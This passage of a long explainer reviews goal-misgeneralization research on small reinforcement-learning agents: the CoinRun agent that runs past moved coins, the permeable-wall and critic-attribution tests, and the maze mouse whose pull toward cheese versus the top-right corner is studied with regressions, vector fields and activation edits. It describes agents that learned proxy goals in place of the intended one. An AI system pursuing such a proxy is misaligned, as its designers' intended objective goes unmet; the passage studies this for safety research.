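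Their comparison is also biased. "Pick up the coin" without the second clause would earn full reward too, and it is not obviously more complex than "go to the end". A commenter on the post thought the order in which things are learned might matter more than the size of the region. In the tree-chopping game in *Goal Misgeneralization*, for example, the agent learned an unconditional habit before it learned the condition. Trees there grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent first learned to chop any tree it could, wiped out the trees in most copies of the game, and learned to leave trees alone when few remained only after a long period with almost no reward. But it could hardly have learned this earlier, because it met scarce trees only after it had become good at chopping.

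The thresholds do not closely match the simplicity of the rules either. adamShimi guessed that the smaller the gap in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal, the fewer counterexamples an agent should need. He noticed that CoinRun goes against this, since running right looks far simpler than seeking a coin, yet few examples corrected it. Finding a corner in a maze is more complex than running right, so the gap should be smaller there, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10 percent counterexamples. The two experiments differ in too many ways for this to refute the idea, though it does make it hard to predict a threshold from how simple a rule sounds.

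The dish game gives more direct evidence, because the researchers changed how prominent the proxy was and kept the reward the same. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, one for the walls, one for the mouse, one for the cheese and one or more for the dish. With a single grid for the dish, ordinary sampling was fairly robust even when few levels separated dish and cheese. When more grids carried the same information about the dish, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. When two cues are equally rewarding, agents can evidently favor the one that is easier to pick up. The experiment changed prominence in the input, however, and an agent may find moving right easy for a different reason, such as needing only one button.

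### What a threshold can show

The researchers trained a separate agent from scratch for each share of counterexamples, so 2 percent or 10 percent is not a point where an agent gave up one goal and adopted another. A counterexample might replace a goal, add a tendency to go for the object, or strengthen a response to the object that the network already had. Telling these apart requires knowing what the network was like before it saw counterexamples.

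The first two are especially hard to separate in CoinRun. The coin is always somewhere ahead of the character, so an agent that runs right and turns toward any coin it sees will collect coins just as well as an agent that wants coins and runs right to look for them. Both descriptions fit the DeepMind agent's success on coins in the middle of the level. One could start the character at the right-hand end with the coin out of sight to the left. An agent with only the two tendencies would stay at the wall, while an agent that wanted coins and could search would turn back. But an agent that stayed might still want coins and never have learned to search leftward, because no training level required it.

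Mazes can better separate seeking the cheese from heading to the corner, since the two often lie in different directions from the first steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained one agent for each combination of training method and share of distinguishing levels, those with the cheese away from its usual corner. They ran each agent on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different place each time. With more distinguishing levels, or better selection of them, the agents collected the cheese in a larger part of the maze, though some still failed in particular places. An agent that had switched its goal from the corner to the cheese should have improved everywhere together, unless some places were simply harder to reach. The patchy improvement fits better with a tendency that spreads from one region to the next, but the maps of these results record only the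 reward, so a failure could also mean that the mouse got lost.

The third possibility, that the response was already there, gets some support from how quickly agents can change. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained was taking many more coins after only 100,000 further steps. But speed alone isn't conclusive, because a network that can already recognise monsters and ledges may quickly learn to recognise a coin for the first time. Trinh and colleagues also found no sign of the coin in their standard agent's features.

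The longer runs in the dish game come closest to showing such a change as it happens, because the researchers tested the same agents every 100 million steps. At a share of 0.1 percent, the average return on distinguishing levels rose gradually over three training runs. This may reflect a tendency gaining strength in each agent, or three agents that each switched abruptly at a different time.

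## The wall test and what the value function tracks

Moving the coin did not show whether the CoinRun agent heads for the tall wall at the end of the level or just runs right, so Langosco and colleagues changed the wall. They also examined the critic to see what in the image raises its estimate of future reward.

### A wall the character can run through

Langosco and colleagues put a trained agent into levels where the character could pass through the end wall. A wall-seeking agent should stop there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it kept moving right through it. Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

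The behaviour is stable. If the 114 cases are independent, an agent that stopped at the wall more than about 2.6 percent of the time would have less than a one in twenty chance of never stopping there in all 114. But the number of cases does not help us interpret the behaviour, and the test is weaker evidence about what the behaviour means than it looks.

Coming back to the wall would be hard for this agent even if it had learned to seek it. In training the wall was always ahead of the character, so the network never saw it from the far side or had a reason to run left toward it. The network also has no memory, so once the wall has scrolled off the screen, the agent can't tell where the wall is. Stopping is a fairer test, since the wall is in full view as the character approaches, but training never required that either, because the level ended when the character arrived. A policy that presses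 right, and jumps when something blocks it, will run through a permeable wall and bounce against a solid one, much like the agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested.

### What raises the critic's estimate

Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

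In training, the critic's estimates were correctly highest at the end of the level, and the shorter delay explains little of the rise. Langosco and colleagues plot the estimate for only one episode, in which the character stands just left of the wall at about step 35. If the agent were certain of success from the start, the correct estimate would rise only from 10 × 0.999^35, or 9.66, to nearly 10. Any larger rise has to come from the lower risk of dying near the end, and that lower risk made the wall a very good sign in training that the reward was near.

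When the coin is moved, the same sign is badly misleading. A character that has missed the coin and reached the end will usually earn nothing more, as the *CoinRun videos* from the DeepMind experiment show. Yet the critic that Langosco and colleagues tested gives its highest estimates in this part of the level. This is clearly a failure to generalize, but it is a false prediction, and calling it a "goal" stretches the word because the critic chooses no actions.

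There are at least two possible reasons the coin had no measured effect. The network may not detect coins away from the wall, or it may detect them while its later layers give them no weight. An average over many images can't distinguish between these explanations, and it could also hide a strong response to coins in a few settings. Langosco and colleagues do not say whether they compared the same scenes with and without the coin. Any other differences between the scenes would add noise and make a small effect harder to find.

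The researchers also wanted to know which part of the image raises the critic's estimate at the end of the level. For each pixel, they computed the gradient of the critic's output, meaning how fast the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly, and drew the results as attribution maps. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too. The researchers used only the size of each effect because its sign was often hard to interpret. For example, a buzzsaw, which kills the character, could appear to raise the estimate. From the maps alone, they conclude only that the wall seems more important than the coin, which may still matter somewhat.

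Even that slightly overstates what the maps show, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change and can miss a large contribution. Suppose a coin detector adds to the estimate as its activation rises from 0 to 1, and adds nothing further above 1. When a visible coin raises the activation to 2, the gradient is zero, although removing the coin would lower the estimate by everything the detector had added.

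### The coin detector in an earlier network

*Understanding RL Vision*, which Jacob Hilton and colleagues published in the online journal Distill in 2020, used a method that avoids this problem. They scaled the activations in one hidden layer of a CoinRun network up from zero to their actual values and added up the gradient of the critic's estimate along the way. This gives each activation a contribution, and the contributions sum to the difference between the critic's estimate for the image and its estimate when the layer's activations are all zero, so the saturated coin detector's contribution would be counted in full.

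The layer has 32 channels, which the researchers reduced to a few combinations. They labelled each combination by looking at the patches of the game that activated it most. Several corresponded to objects, including buzzsaws, enemies moving left, long left-facing walls and coins. Coins usually raised the estimate. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the estimated chance of success from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network misidentified it as a coin.

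So this critic responded to coins, and the one that Langosco and colleagues tested apparently did not. The networks differ in many ways. Hilton's was smaller, trained for about 2 billion steps instead of 200 million, and played the original CoinRun instead of the Procgen version. But the difference that matters most is probably in the levels. Hilton's team examined the network on ordinary ones, where coins and long walls always appear together, and they warn that attribution can divide the credit between two such features almost arbitrarily. In their toy example, the estimate ought to rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could equally give nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall:

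| Points for coin and wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Only the column for both objects applies in training, and the rows agree there. To tell the rows apart, an experimenter has to show the critic one object without the other, as Langosco and colleagues did when they compared images with and without coins. Their result looks like the bottom row. Because the comparison separates the two objects, it is better evidence about the coin than any attribution on ordinary levels. However, a network need not add up the evidence from the two objects. It could respond only to a coin beside a wall, since every training coin was beside one, and the yellow-brown shape's position beside a wall may not be a coincidence.

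Hilton's team went beyond attribution for some hazards by editing the network's weights. To test the buzzsaw detector, they stopped its signal from reaching the next layer and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws killed it in 12.76 percent of levels, up from 0.37 percent before the edit, while other failures hardly changed. The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, since the original agent died in about 32 percent of levels when buzzsaws were invisible. Still, this is good evidence that the detector affects what the agent does.

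They report no such edit for coins. On ordinary levels the edit would show little, because an agent that runs to the end touches the coin whether or not it can see it. Levels with a moved coin would be a better test. If a coin-blind agent took as many coins there as before, the coin detector would have no influence on its moves, whatever its effect on the critic. That result seems likely, since this network also ran past moved coins, but nobody appears to have tried the test.

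### How the actor and the critic can part ways

In the episode that Langosco and colleagues plot, the critic's value estimate peaks just left of the permeable wall, and the character keeps running past that point. They conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies, since the critic assigns high value to being at the wall while the actor moves right. They describe the actor's proxy as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic learns from the reward and the actor learns largely from the critic.

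The training rule shows how this can happen. After each step, the algorithm computes

δ = *r* + 0.999 × *V*(new state) − *V*(old state),

where *r* is the reward for the step and *V* is the critic's estimate. The sign of δ, combined with the δ of the steps that follow, decides whether the action becomes more or less likely. The later steps count for less, each by a factor of about 0.95, so 13 steps ahead the weight has fallen to about half.

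In an invented example, jumping over a pit raises *V* from 9.2 to 9.4, so δ is about +0.19 and the algorithm reinforces the jump. Running through the wall lowers *V* from 9.8 to 9.3, so δ is about −0.51 and further training would discourage it. But the test involves no further training. In ordinary levels, the wall was solid and the level ended at the coin, so the agent never experienced a drop in the estimate just beyond the wall. Instead, the estimate repeatedly rose as the character moved right. The critic's estimate can therefore peak at the wall without the actor having learned to stay there.

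Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to the inductive biases of the two parts, but a simpler explanation may be enough. The actor and the critic read the same image features but learn to output different things. The critic's output has to vary from scene to scene, while the actor's best action in most scenes is to go right. In the unfamiliar space beyond the wall, each may produce something close to its usual output, with the critic giving a middling estimate and the actor moving right. The character would then run on while the estimate fell, as in the experiment, even if neither part had learned anything about the wall as a destination. One could test this by checking whether the network reacts the same way to other unfamiliar scenes that contain no wall.

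Whichever explanation is right, the critic does not reliably predict what this agent will do. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that this kind of mismatch between the critic and the agent's behavior could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true value function.

### Direction or destination

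The wall test does not distinguish a reflex of pressing right from a goal of getting as far right as possible, since either would take the character through the wall. The result is even consistent with the older description by Koch and colleagues, that the agent heads for the far right end of the level, if a wall the character can pass through does not count as the end.

These accounts remain hard to tell apart because, in the game as Cobbe and colleagues designed it, the rewarded direction is always the direction of the destination. Langosco and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and the DeepMind group in *Goal Misgeneralization* all later moved the coin but left the start at the far left. Nobody appears to have published a CoinRun test with mirrored levels or a different starting point.

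Starting the character in the middle of a level would help less than one might expect. The wall and the right-hand end would both still be to its right, so an agent would run right on any of these accounts. Only a coin placed to its left could show anything new, namely whether the agent turns back for it. Starting the character to the right of the wall is more useful, because the direction and the wall then lie on opposite sides. Other changes separate other pairs:

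| Test | Reflex: press right | Goal: as far right as possible | Goal: be at the end wall | Goal: cross to the far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable wall (done) | goes through | goes through | stops or returns | unclear |
| Start just beyond a permeable wall | goes right | goes right | goes left | unclear |
| Mirrored level, start at the right | stays | stays | probably stays | goes left |
| Way forward first leads back left | gets stuck | turns back | turns back | turns back |

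In a mirrored level, the character would start beside a tall left-facing wall, much like the one that marks the end of an ordinary level. An agent that seeks such walls would stay put, as would an agent that presses right. If the critic's value estimate depends on the wall, it should be high at the start of a mirrored level, even though all the hazards are still ahead.

Only the last test in the table distinguishes a rightward reflex from a goal of getting as far right as possible. Failure there would be ambiguous, because the agent might have the goal but never have learned to go far back to the left. Failure on the mirrored level would be ambiguous too, because every sprite and wall would face the wrong way. An agent that stayed at the right-hand edge might do so because it had learned to go right or because it couldn't interpret the reversed images.

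A better experiment would also change the training. The agent would train on equal numbers of ordinary and mirrored levels, always with the coin at the far end from the start, and then be tested with the coin moved. Pressing right every time would fail in half of the training levels, so the agent would have to use the picture to decide which way to run. If it still ran past moved coins, a fixed habit of going right could not be the reason. It might have learned to seek the far end, or to keep running whichever way the character already faces.

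## Predicting which way the maze agent will turn

An agent's choice between object and place is easier to study in a maze than in CoinRun because it happens at one identifiable point, the decision square. Mini and colleagues studied how one network makes this choice. It was one of several networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions, and its cheese was placed within the top-right 5×5 squares during training.

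### What the agent did in 5,239 mazes

The team picked 10,000 maze seeds at random and let the agent play each maze once, with the cheese anywhere in the maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square, because the agent never has to choose in them. They also discarded mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 region used in training, both to test behaviour outside the training conditions and because cheese there is probably only a few steps from the decision square. That left 5,239 runs.

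The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the selected mazes, or about 3,740. The earlier finding that the agent ignores the cheese came from one trained with the cheese always in the corner, and it does not hold for this network. The cheese in the selected mazes is never on the way to the corner, so the agent couldn't have found it by chance on that route. The count could still include a few runs in which the agent went to the corner and then wandered back, since it records only whether the agent got the cheese. But the team also looked at the decision squares of 100 mazes, where the network's median probability of taking the first step toward the cheese was 0.81.

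The other 28.6 percent includes some runs in which the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. The statistics divide runs only by whether the mouse reached the cheese, so these runs fall into the same group as the corner runs.

### Three distances

The team tested whether eleven features of each maze's layout predict the agent's choice. Ten are distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the top-right square, measured either in a straight line or in steps along the corridors. The eleventh is the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the game grid.

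The team used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*s*). A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. The team fitted the coefficients on 80 percent of the mazes and checked the predictions on the rest, repeating this over random splits. Always predicting "reaches the cheese" is right 71.4 percent of the time, so a useful feature has to give more accurate predictions than that.

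Six features did so individually, all with negative coefficients. Three of them survived further checks, and together they gave the right answer 82.4 percent of the time:

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
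| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The constant is 1.355. These coefficients make sense only if the team rescaled the distances, since otherwise the mouse would almost never go for cheese ten squares from the corner. If the unit is one standard deviation from the average maze, the mouse's predicted chance of reaching the cheese is about 79 percent in an average maze. Moving the cheese one unit further from the corner, with the other distances unchanged, lowers that to 49 percent. However, Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and base their conclusions on the signs.

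Predictions based on the three distances are still wrong for 17.6 percent of runs. The agent picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it computes, so even someone who knew its tendencies perfectly would mispredict some runs, and nobody has estimated how many.

### Distances that go together

This analysis is hard to interpret because the distances are strongly related. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.886 across these mazes. As with attribution to the coin and the wall, a regression can split the weight between two such features in many ways and can even give one of them the wrong sign.

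The variance inflation factor measures how many times larger the variance of a coefficient becomes because its feature is correlated with the others. Values above 4 are usually taken as a warning. Among the six useful features, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and from the cheese to the 5×5 region both had values of about 108, because the two distances are nearly equal.

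Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, described how they dealt with this in a 2023 forum post, *Behavioral Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*. On a statistician's advice, he added and removed features and watched for coefficients that changed sign, because a feature whose sign depends on which others are present is probably standing in for something else. When he ran the regression on all six features over 2,000 random splits of the data, only the three in the table kept their signs. The six-feature regression was right 84.1 percent of the time, so the smaller one loses little accuracy.

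The published accounts disagree on two details. In the six-feature regression, Mini and colleagues give a positive coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Grietzer gives the same number with a minus sign, which must be correct if the coefficient never changed sign. Mini and colleagues also report that none of the three features' coefficients changed sign in 200 regressions on random subsets of the features, but Grietzer reports that the one for the distance from cheese to corner did so a few times.

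The two distances from the decision square still overlap in the final regression, with variance inflation factors of about 4.65. They are hard to separate in the table too, where adding either one to the cheese-to-corner distance gives about 82 percent accuracy and adding both gains only about half a point more. Grietzer calls the procedure non-rigorous and relies partly on mazes that the team edited by hand. When the team lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent reliably became less likely to turn toward the cheese.

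The edits also address the possibility that a mouse picking its moves at random goes astray more often on a longer path. If it had a 98 percent chance of staying on course at each step, it would stay on course for 10 steps 82 percent of the time, but for 30 steps only 55 percent of the time. The team therefore looked at the first move at the decision square. The length of the remaining path can affect that move only through the network's input.

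### Why a straight line matters

A planner that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounts both for delay, responds only to the number of steps to each. If the cheese is two squares away through a wall but twenty steps away by corridor, only the twenty steps matter. So if straight-line distance affects the agent's turns when the number of steps is held fixed, that favours the disposition bundle reading, in which the cheese triggers a response.

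Mini and colleagues draw this conclusion in their main text, where they call the pursuit of cheese "perceptually activated". Their appendix is more cautious, and the evidence justifies the caution. Without the straight-line distance from the decision square, accuracy falls by 0.7 points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. Grietzer found no loss in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Hand edits that change only this distance are hard to make, and the few the team tried gave mixed results. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in a footnote to Grietzer's post that he regretted making one of the distance effects a headline result, very likely this one.

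The distance from the cheese to the corner is stronger evidence against a planner with two fixed prizes. It is also a straight-line distance, and removing it lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 points. Such a planner would have no use for it either, because cheese that is equally easy to reach should be worth the same wherever it lies. In training, however, all the cheese lay near the corner. Grietzer proposes that the mouse learned to go for cheese in conditions where this had been rewarded, and that the tendency weakens gradually as a maze differs more from those conditions. He connects this with shard theory, the view that reinforcement learning produces agents with many separate influences on their decisions, each activated by its own circumstances.

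Grietzer conceded that a more complex planner could fit the agent's choices. It might get a small reward on every turn for being close to the corner and a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, and plan as if the cheese did not end the level. It would then favor cheese near the corner, because fetching it would mean giving up less of the per-turn reward. He doubted that such a model would predict the choices well, but he did not fit one.

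Grietzer's regressions contain a hint of planning. A mouse that compares the journeys to the cheese and the corner should be more willing to go for the cheese when the corner is further away. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so its length is the sum of the two journeys. When Grietzer added this length to the three distances, accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, and its coefficient was positive. So for a given distance to the cheese, the mouse was more likely to go for it when the corner was further away. Grietzer discounted this because the coefficient is negative when the length is the only feature, and because almost any fourth feature brought a similar gain. But a mouse that compares the journeys could produce this change of sign, since a long total path often means that the cheese is far away. Lengthening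 only the path to the corner in hand-edited mazes would test whether the mouse compares them.

### Networks trained on other regions

The team repeated the three-distance regression on the networks whose training regions had sides from 3 to 15 squares, with about 550 mazes for each. The number of steps to the cheese had a negative coefficient in all thirteen networks, and so did the distance from the cheese to the corner. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative in nine networks, exactly zero in three and positive in one. The zeros arise because the regression penalizes large coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful features to zero. This fits the weak result for that distance in the main network.

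The comparison leaves out the networks trained on 1×1 and 2×2 regions because they did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The 2021 description of a mouse that ignores distant cheese therefore fits the networks trained on the smallest regions, but a pull toward distant cheese appears by the 3×3 region. Each region size has only one network, so another training run might shift that boundary.

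### An arrow on every square

The regressions describe what happens after a single square in each maze. To cover the other squares, Ulisse Mini proposed plotting what the team call a vector field. The experimenter places the mouse on each open square, runs the network, and records the probabilities of its moves. The arrow drawn on the square has a horizontal part equal to the probability of going right minus that of going left, and a vertical part equal to the probability of going up minus that of going down. With probabilities of 0.70 for right, 0.10 for left, 0.15 for up and 0.05 for down, the arrow points 0.60 to the right and 0.10 up.

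Since the network has no memory, its moves from a square do not depend on how the mouse got there. One plot therefore shows how the mouse would tend to move if it started from any square in the maze. The arrows lose some information, because a mouse that is equally likely to go left or right produces an arrow of length zero, and so does one that is certain to stand still.

In the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, arrows near the cheese lead to it, and arrows elsewhere lead toward the top right. The network thus finds its way from squares far off its usual route, so it can't be following a memorised path. But cheese close by does not always win. In one maze the arrows lead a mouse that is only three squares north of the cheese away to the corner. (The team chose many of the plots they published because they were interesting, so the plots do not show how common such cases are.)

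In another maze, the arrows away from the cheese lead to a spot on the right-hand side, well below the corner, and the mouse settles there. The team at first treated such cases as exceptions to a pair of goals, cheese and corner, but later decided that the pair was too simple. A stronger preference for the right-hand side than for the top would produce this behaviour, and so would two pulls that cancel out. If the arrows on two neighbouring squares point at each other, a mouse without memory will step back and forth until a random move frees it.

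Vector fields can also test whether the mouse's preferences change as it moves. A planner that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner has no reason to turn back once it sets off for the corner, because every step brings the corner closer and takes the cheese further away. A mouse attracted by straight-line closeness might set off for the corner along a corridor that passes behind the cheese, then turn around because the cheese is now close. Grietzer suspected that the agent is inconsistent in this way, but noted that statistics on decision squares alone can't show whether it is. He and the team did not report a count of such reversals.

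*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later forum study of the same network, plotted vector fields in mazes without any inner walls. With no cheese, the arrows pointed to the top-right corner only near the edges and corners of the open space, and showed no clear direction in the middle. An agent that had the corner as its goal and could navigate in open space should have headed there from everywhere. Adding cheese changed the arrows around it but left distant ones almost unchanged. The cheese's effect on activity in the network's later layers also faded with distance, and was largely gone once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

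This supports a local response to cheese, although the network had never seen a maze without walls, and the arbitrary arrows in the middle may only reflect that unfamiliarity. Open space also can't separate the effect of straight-line distance from that of the number of steps, because no walls force a detour. The sharp fading is in slight tension with Grietzer's impression that closeness acts smoothly. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve whether or not the real effect has a threshold, so its accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of effect this is.

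### Paying for the cheese

The four readings of the moved coin differ on whether the agent cares about the coin at all. In a forum exchange about such experiments, researchers proposed testing whether an agent cares about something by seeing if it will make a detour to reach it. The experimenter places several things that accompanied reward in training so that going for one means a detour from another, then moves them closer or further away. If the agent makes detours for each of them under some conditions, it must care about each to some degree, but it does not value anything for which it never makes a detour.

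All 5,239 runs in the sample offer such a detour. The mouse can reach the cheese only by leaving the route to the corner, and the level ends when it reaches the cheese. By this standard the 5×5 network cares about the cheese, since it took the detour in most of the runs. It also seems to care about the corner, or at least about the upper right, because in many other runs it passed up reachable cheese to go there. The 1×1 and 2×2 networks show no sign of caring about distant cheese.

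How far the mouse will detour for cheese varies in a way that a fixed value for the cheese can't explain. The team found that it went four squares out of its way in one maze, where the cheese was near the corner, but would not go two in another, where the cheese was further from the corner. The detour it will make depends on where the cheese is, as we would expect on the disposition bundle reading.

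Detours alone don't distinguish a goal from a triggered response, since a moth that leaves its course to circle a lamp makes a harmful detour too. An agent that never makes a detour might still value the object but fail to detect it, like the network imagined earlier that sees coins only next to the end wall.

### Predictions recorded beforehand

After seeing a result, people easily believe they would have expected it. The team members therefore wrote down their own predictions as they worked, and in early 2023, before the results came out, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. An appendix listed ten ways in which closeness between the cheese, the decision square and the corner might make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, with the other factors held fixed, and readers were asked to give a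 probability for each.

One reader's answers can be compared with the regressions:

| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when… | Reader's probability | What the regressions found |
|---|---|---|
| the cheese is near the decision square, straight line | 70% | weak support |
| the cheese is near the decision square, steps | 73% | supported |
| the cheese is near the top-right square, straight line | 90% | supported, strongest effect |
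| the cheese is near the top-right square, steps | 92% | true alone, reversed with the others held fixed |
| the decision square is near the top-right square, steps | 32% | not supported |

This reader did well but got one confident prediction wrong. Another, who had already talked with the team, expected only straight-line distance to the cheese to matter, perhaps with a sharp cut-off at about five squares. Someone else was 75 percent confident that, in very large mazes, the mouse would reach cheese in the top-left or bottom-right corner less than a third of the time. When a reader asked for the actual rate after the results appeared, Turner replied that the team did not have answers to all the questions. The rate would be useful because an average of 71.4 percent may include very poor results in those two corners.

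TurnTrout also asked what was going on inside the network. Readers split their probability between a single objective that the network plans toward, several goals activated by context, and something weirder. One reader put 80 percent on the single objective. Two put 10 percent on it, one favouring several goals and the other something weirder. A fourth put 99 percent on something weirder and wrote that the probability of several goals depended on the definition. That objection is fair. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several context-dependent goals, but they gave no rule for telling that option from something weirder, so the forecasts can't be scored.

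Before the project began, Turner used shard theory to predict the effect of straight-line distance, though this effect has the weakest support. More generally, a commenter on the call for predictions pointed out that someone whose prediction fails can explain the failure away and keep the assumption behind it, unless they also wrote down what they would expect if the assumption were false. The ten propositions include no such alternative. A reader who thought the mouse simply had a habit of going up and right could give much the same probabilities as a believer in shard theory.

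### Was the training too narrow?

A commenter on Grietzer's post argued that these patterns exist only because the training was so limited. In the commenter's view, the distances matter only while the mouse often misses the cheese, and slightly better training would produce a mouse that nearly always finds it. The commenter suggested placing the cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner during training, or on 25 random squares spread over the whole maze. The commenter expected such a mouse to just go to the cheese, rather than learn a habit for each corner plus an attraction to cheese.

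The commenter also thought the agent was too weak to show how more capable agents decide, and proposed training DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, on the same mazes. They offered even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90 percent of the time in the test. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that, and very surprised if it got the cheese more than 99 percent of the time. The two discussed a bet, but neither ran the experiment during the exchange.

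Turner replied that the network was not weak. It got the cheese in nearly every training level, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer, which suggests that the full-size network had capacity to spare. Ulisse Mini had trained fresh networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Turner also noted that even the agent trained on a 15×15 region, which covers most or all of many mazes, sometimes went to the top right instead of the cheese. He agreed that training on 25 squares spread over the whole maze would probably produce an agent closer to one that seeks cheese everywhere.

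The commenter had predicted that the 15×15 agent would get the cheese more than 95 percent of the time, and Turner, looking at the reward plot that Langosco and colleagues had published, called it a nice prediction. If it is right, that agent failed in at most a few dozen of the 550 or so mazes in its regression, which is little evidence that the same distances govern its choices. The objection matters less for the 5×5 agent. Its narrow training gave it a reason to treat the corner and the cheese as nearly the same thing, and there were about 1,500 failures to analyse. It is still uncertain whether an agent with broader training would be a bundle of tendencies that happen to agree in almost every maze, or would have something more like a single goal. A success rate close to 100 percent would not distinguish the two.

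## Editing the maze agent's activations

The regressions and vector fields describe where the mouse turns, but not what inside the network makes it turn. To find out, Mini and colleagues ran the 5×5 network on mazes, overwrote some of its activations (the numbers its units output) partway through the calculation, let the rest run as usual, and observed how the mouse's behaviour changed. This requires no further training.

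### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network passes the picture through 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input. Mini and colleagues worked at a point about halfway through, where the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that works as a coarse map of the maze, so there are 32,768 activations in all. The game grid is 25×25, so each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide.

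Grietzer found the most useful channel, number 55, by looking through the channels that change when cheese appears. Its values are positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese does. The team inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that follow the cheese. When Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the pull toward the cheese weakened slightly and he saw no other change in behaviour.

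The cheese signal seems to form gradually. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined earlier layers of a maze network from the same family. First-layer channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none picked out the mouse or the cheese. In the next block of layers, several channels responded near the mouse, but none responded only to the cheese. Trim and Grayston suggested that the network might have learned to ignore the cheese because it always appeared in similar places, or that it needed deeper layers to identify it. The eleven channels support the second explanation because they appear slightly deeper in the network.

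A channel's activations can track the cheese's position without affecting the mouse's moves, so Mini and colleagues swapped activations between mazes. They ran the network on a second maze with different walls and saved the activations of the eleven channels. Then they ran it on the original maze, replacing those channels' activations with the saved ones. If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Otherwise, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved to its position in the second maze.

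In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Because some actions changed even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels must also carry other information, perhaps about the walls. The 40 percent is harder to judge because the swap would not change the action every time even if the channels carried the cheese's position perfectly. A mouse already heading for the corner would keep going if the cheese seemed to move to another place that didn't attract it. A natural comparison would be how often the action changes when the experimenter moves the real cheese, but the paper does not give that figure.

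Another version of the test gave a weaker result. The team used causal scrubbing, a method that checks a claim about what part of a network computes by randomizing everything the claim treats as irrelevant. For the first 30 mazes, they measured how much the swaps changed the action probabilities on average over all open squares:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
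|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the team expected, the position of the cheese matters when the eleven channels are swapped, while it makes no difference for the others. But most of the effect of swapping the eleven remains even when the cheese is in the same place, and that remaining effect is larger than the effect of swapping random channels. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Mini and colleagues called this result a bit weaker than Turner would have expected if their account were right. They suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's moves.

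The percentages are small partly because they average over the whole maze. In most corridors the mouse moves the same way wherever the cheese is, so the average dilutes a few large changes at junctions. A commenter on the post suggested weighting squares by how much time the mouse would spend there in the long run. The decision-square test avoids most of this problem, so it is better evidence that the channels affect the mouse's choice.

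### Steering the mouse with one number

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false signal there should attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value 5.5 on one maze, and it also worked in others.

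To measure this retargeting, they used what they call the normalized path probability. Suppose the only direct route from the start to a given square takes *t* steps, and the network gives the correct moves probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ. The score is

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*),

the geometric mean of the probabilities. Take a path of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of walking it without a mistake is their product, 0.0729, and the fourth root of that is about 0.52. The root makes long and short paths comparable, since a mouse with the same probability at every step gets the same score at any distance.

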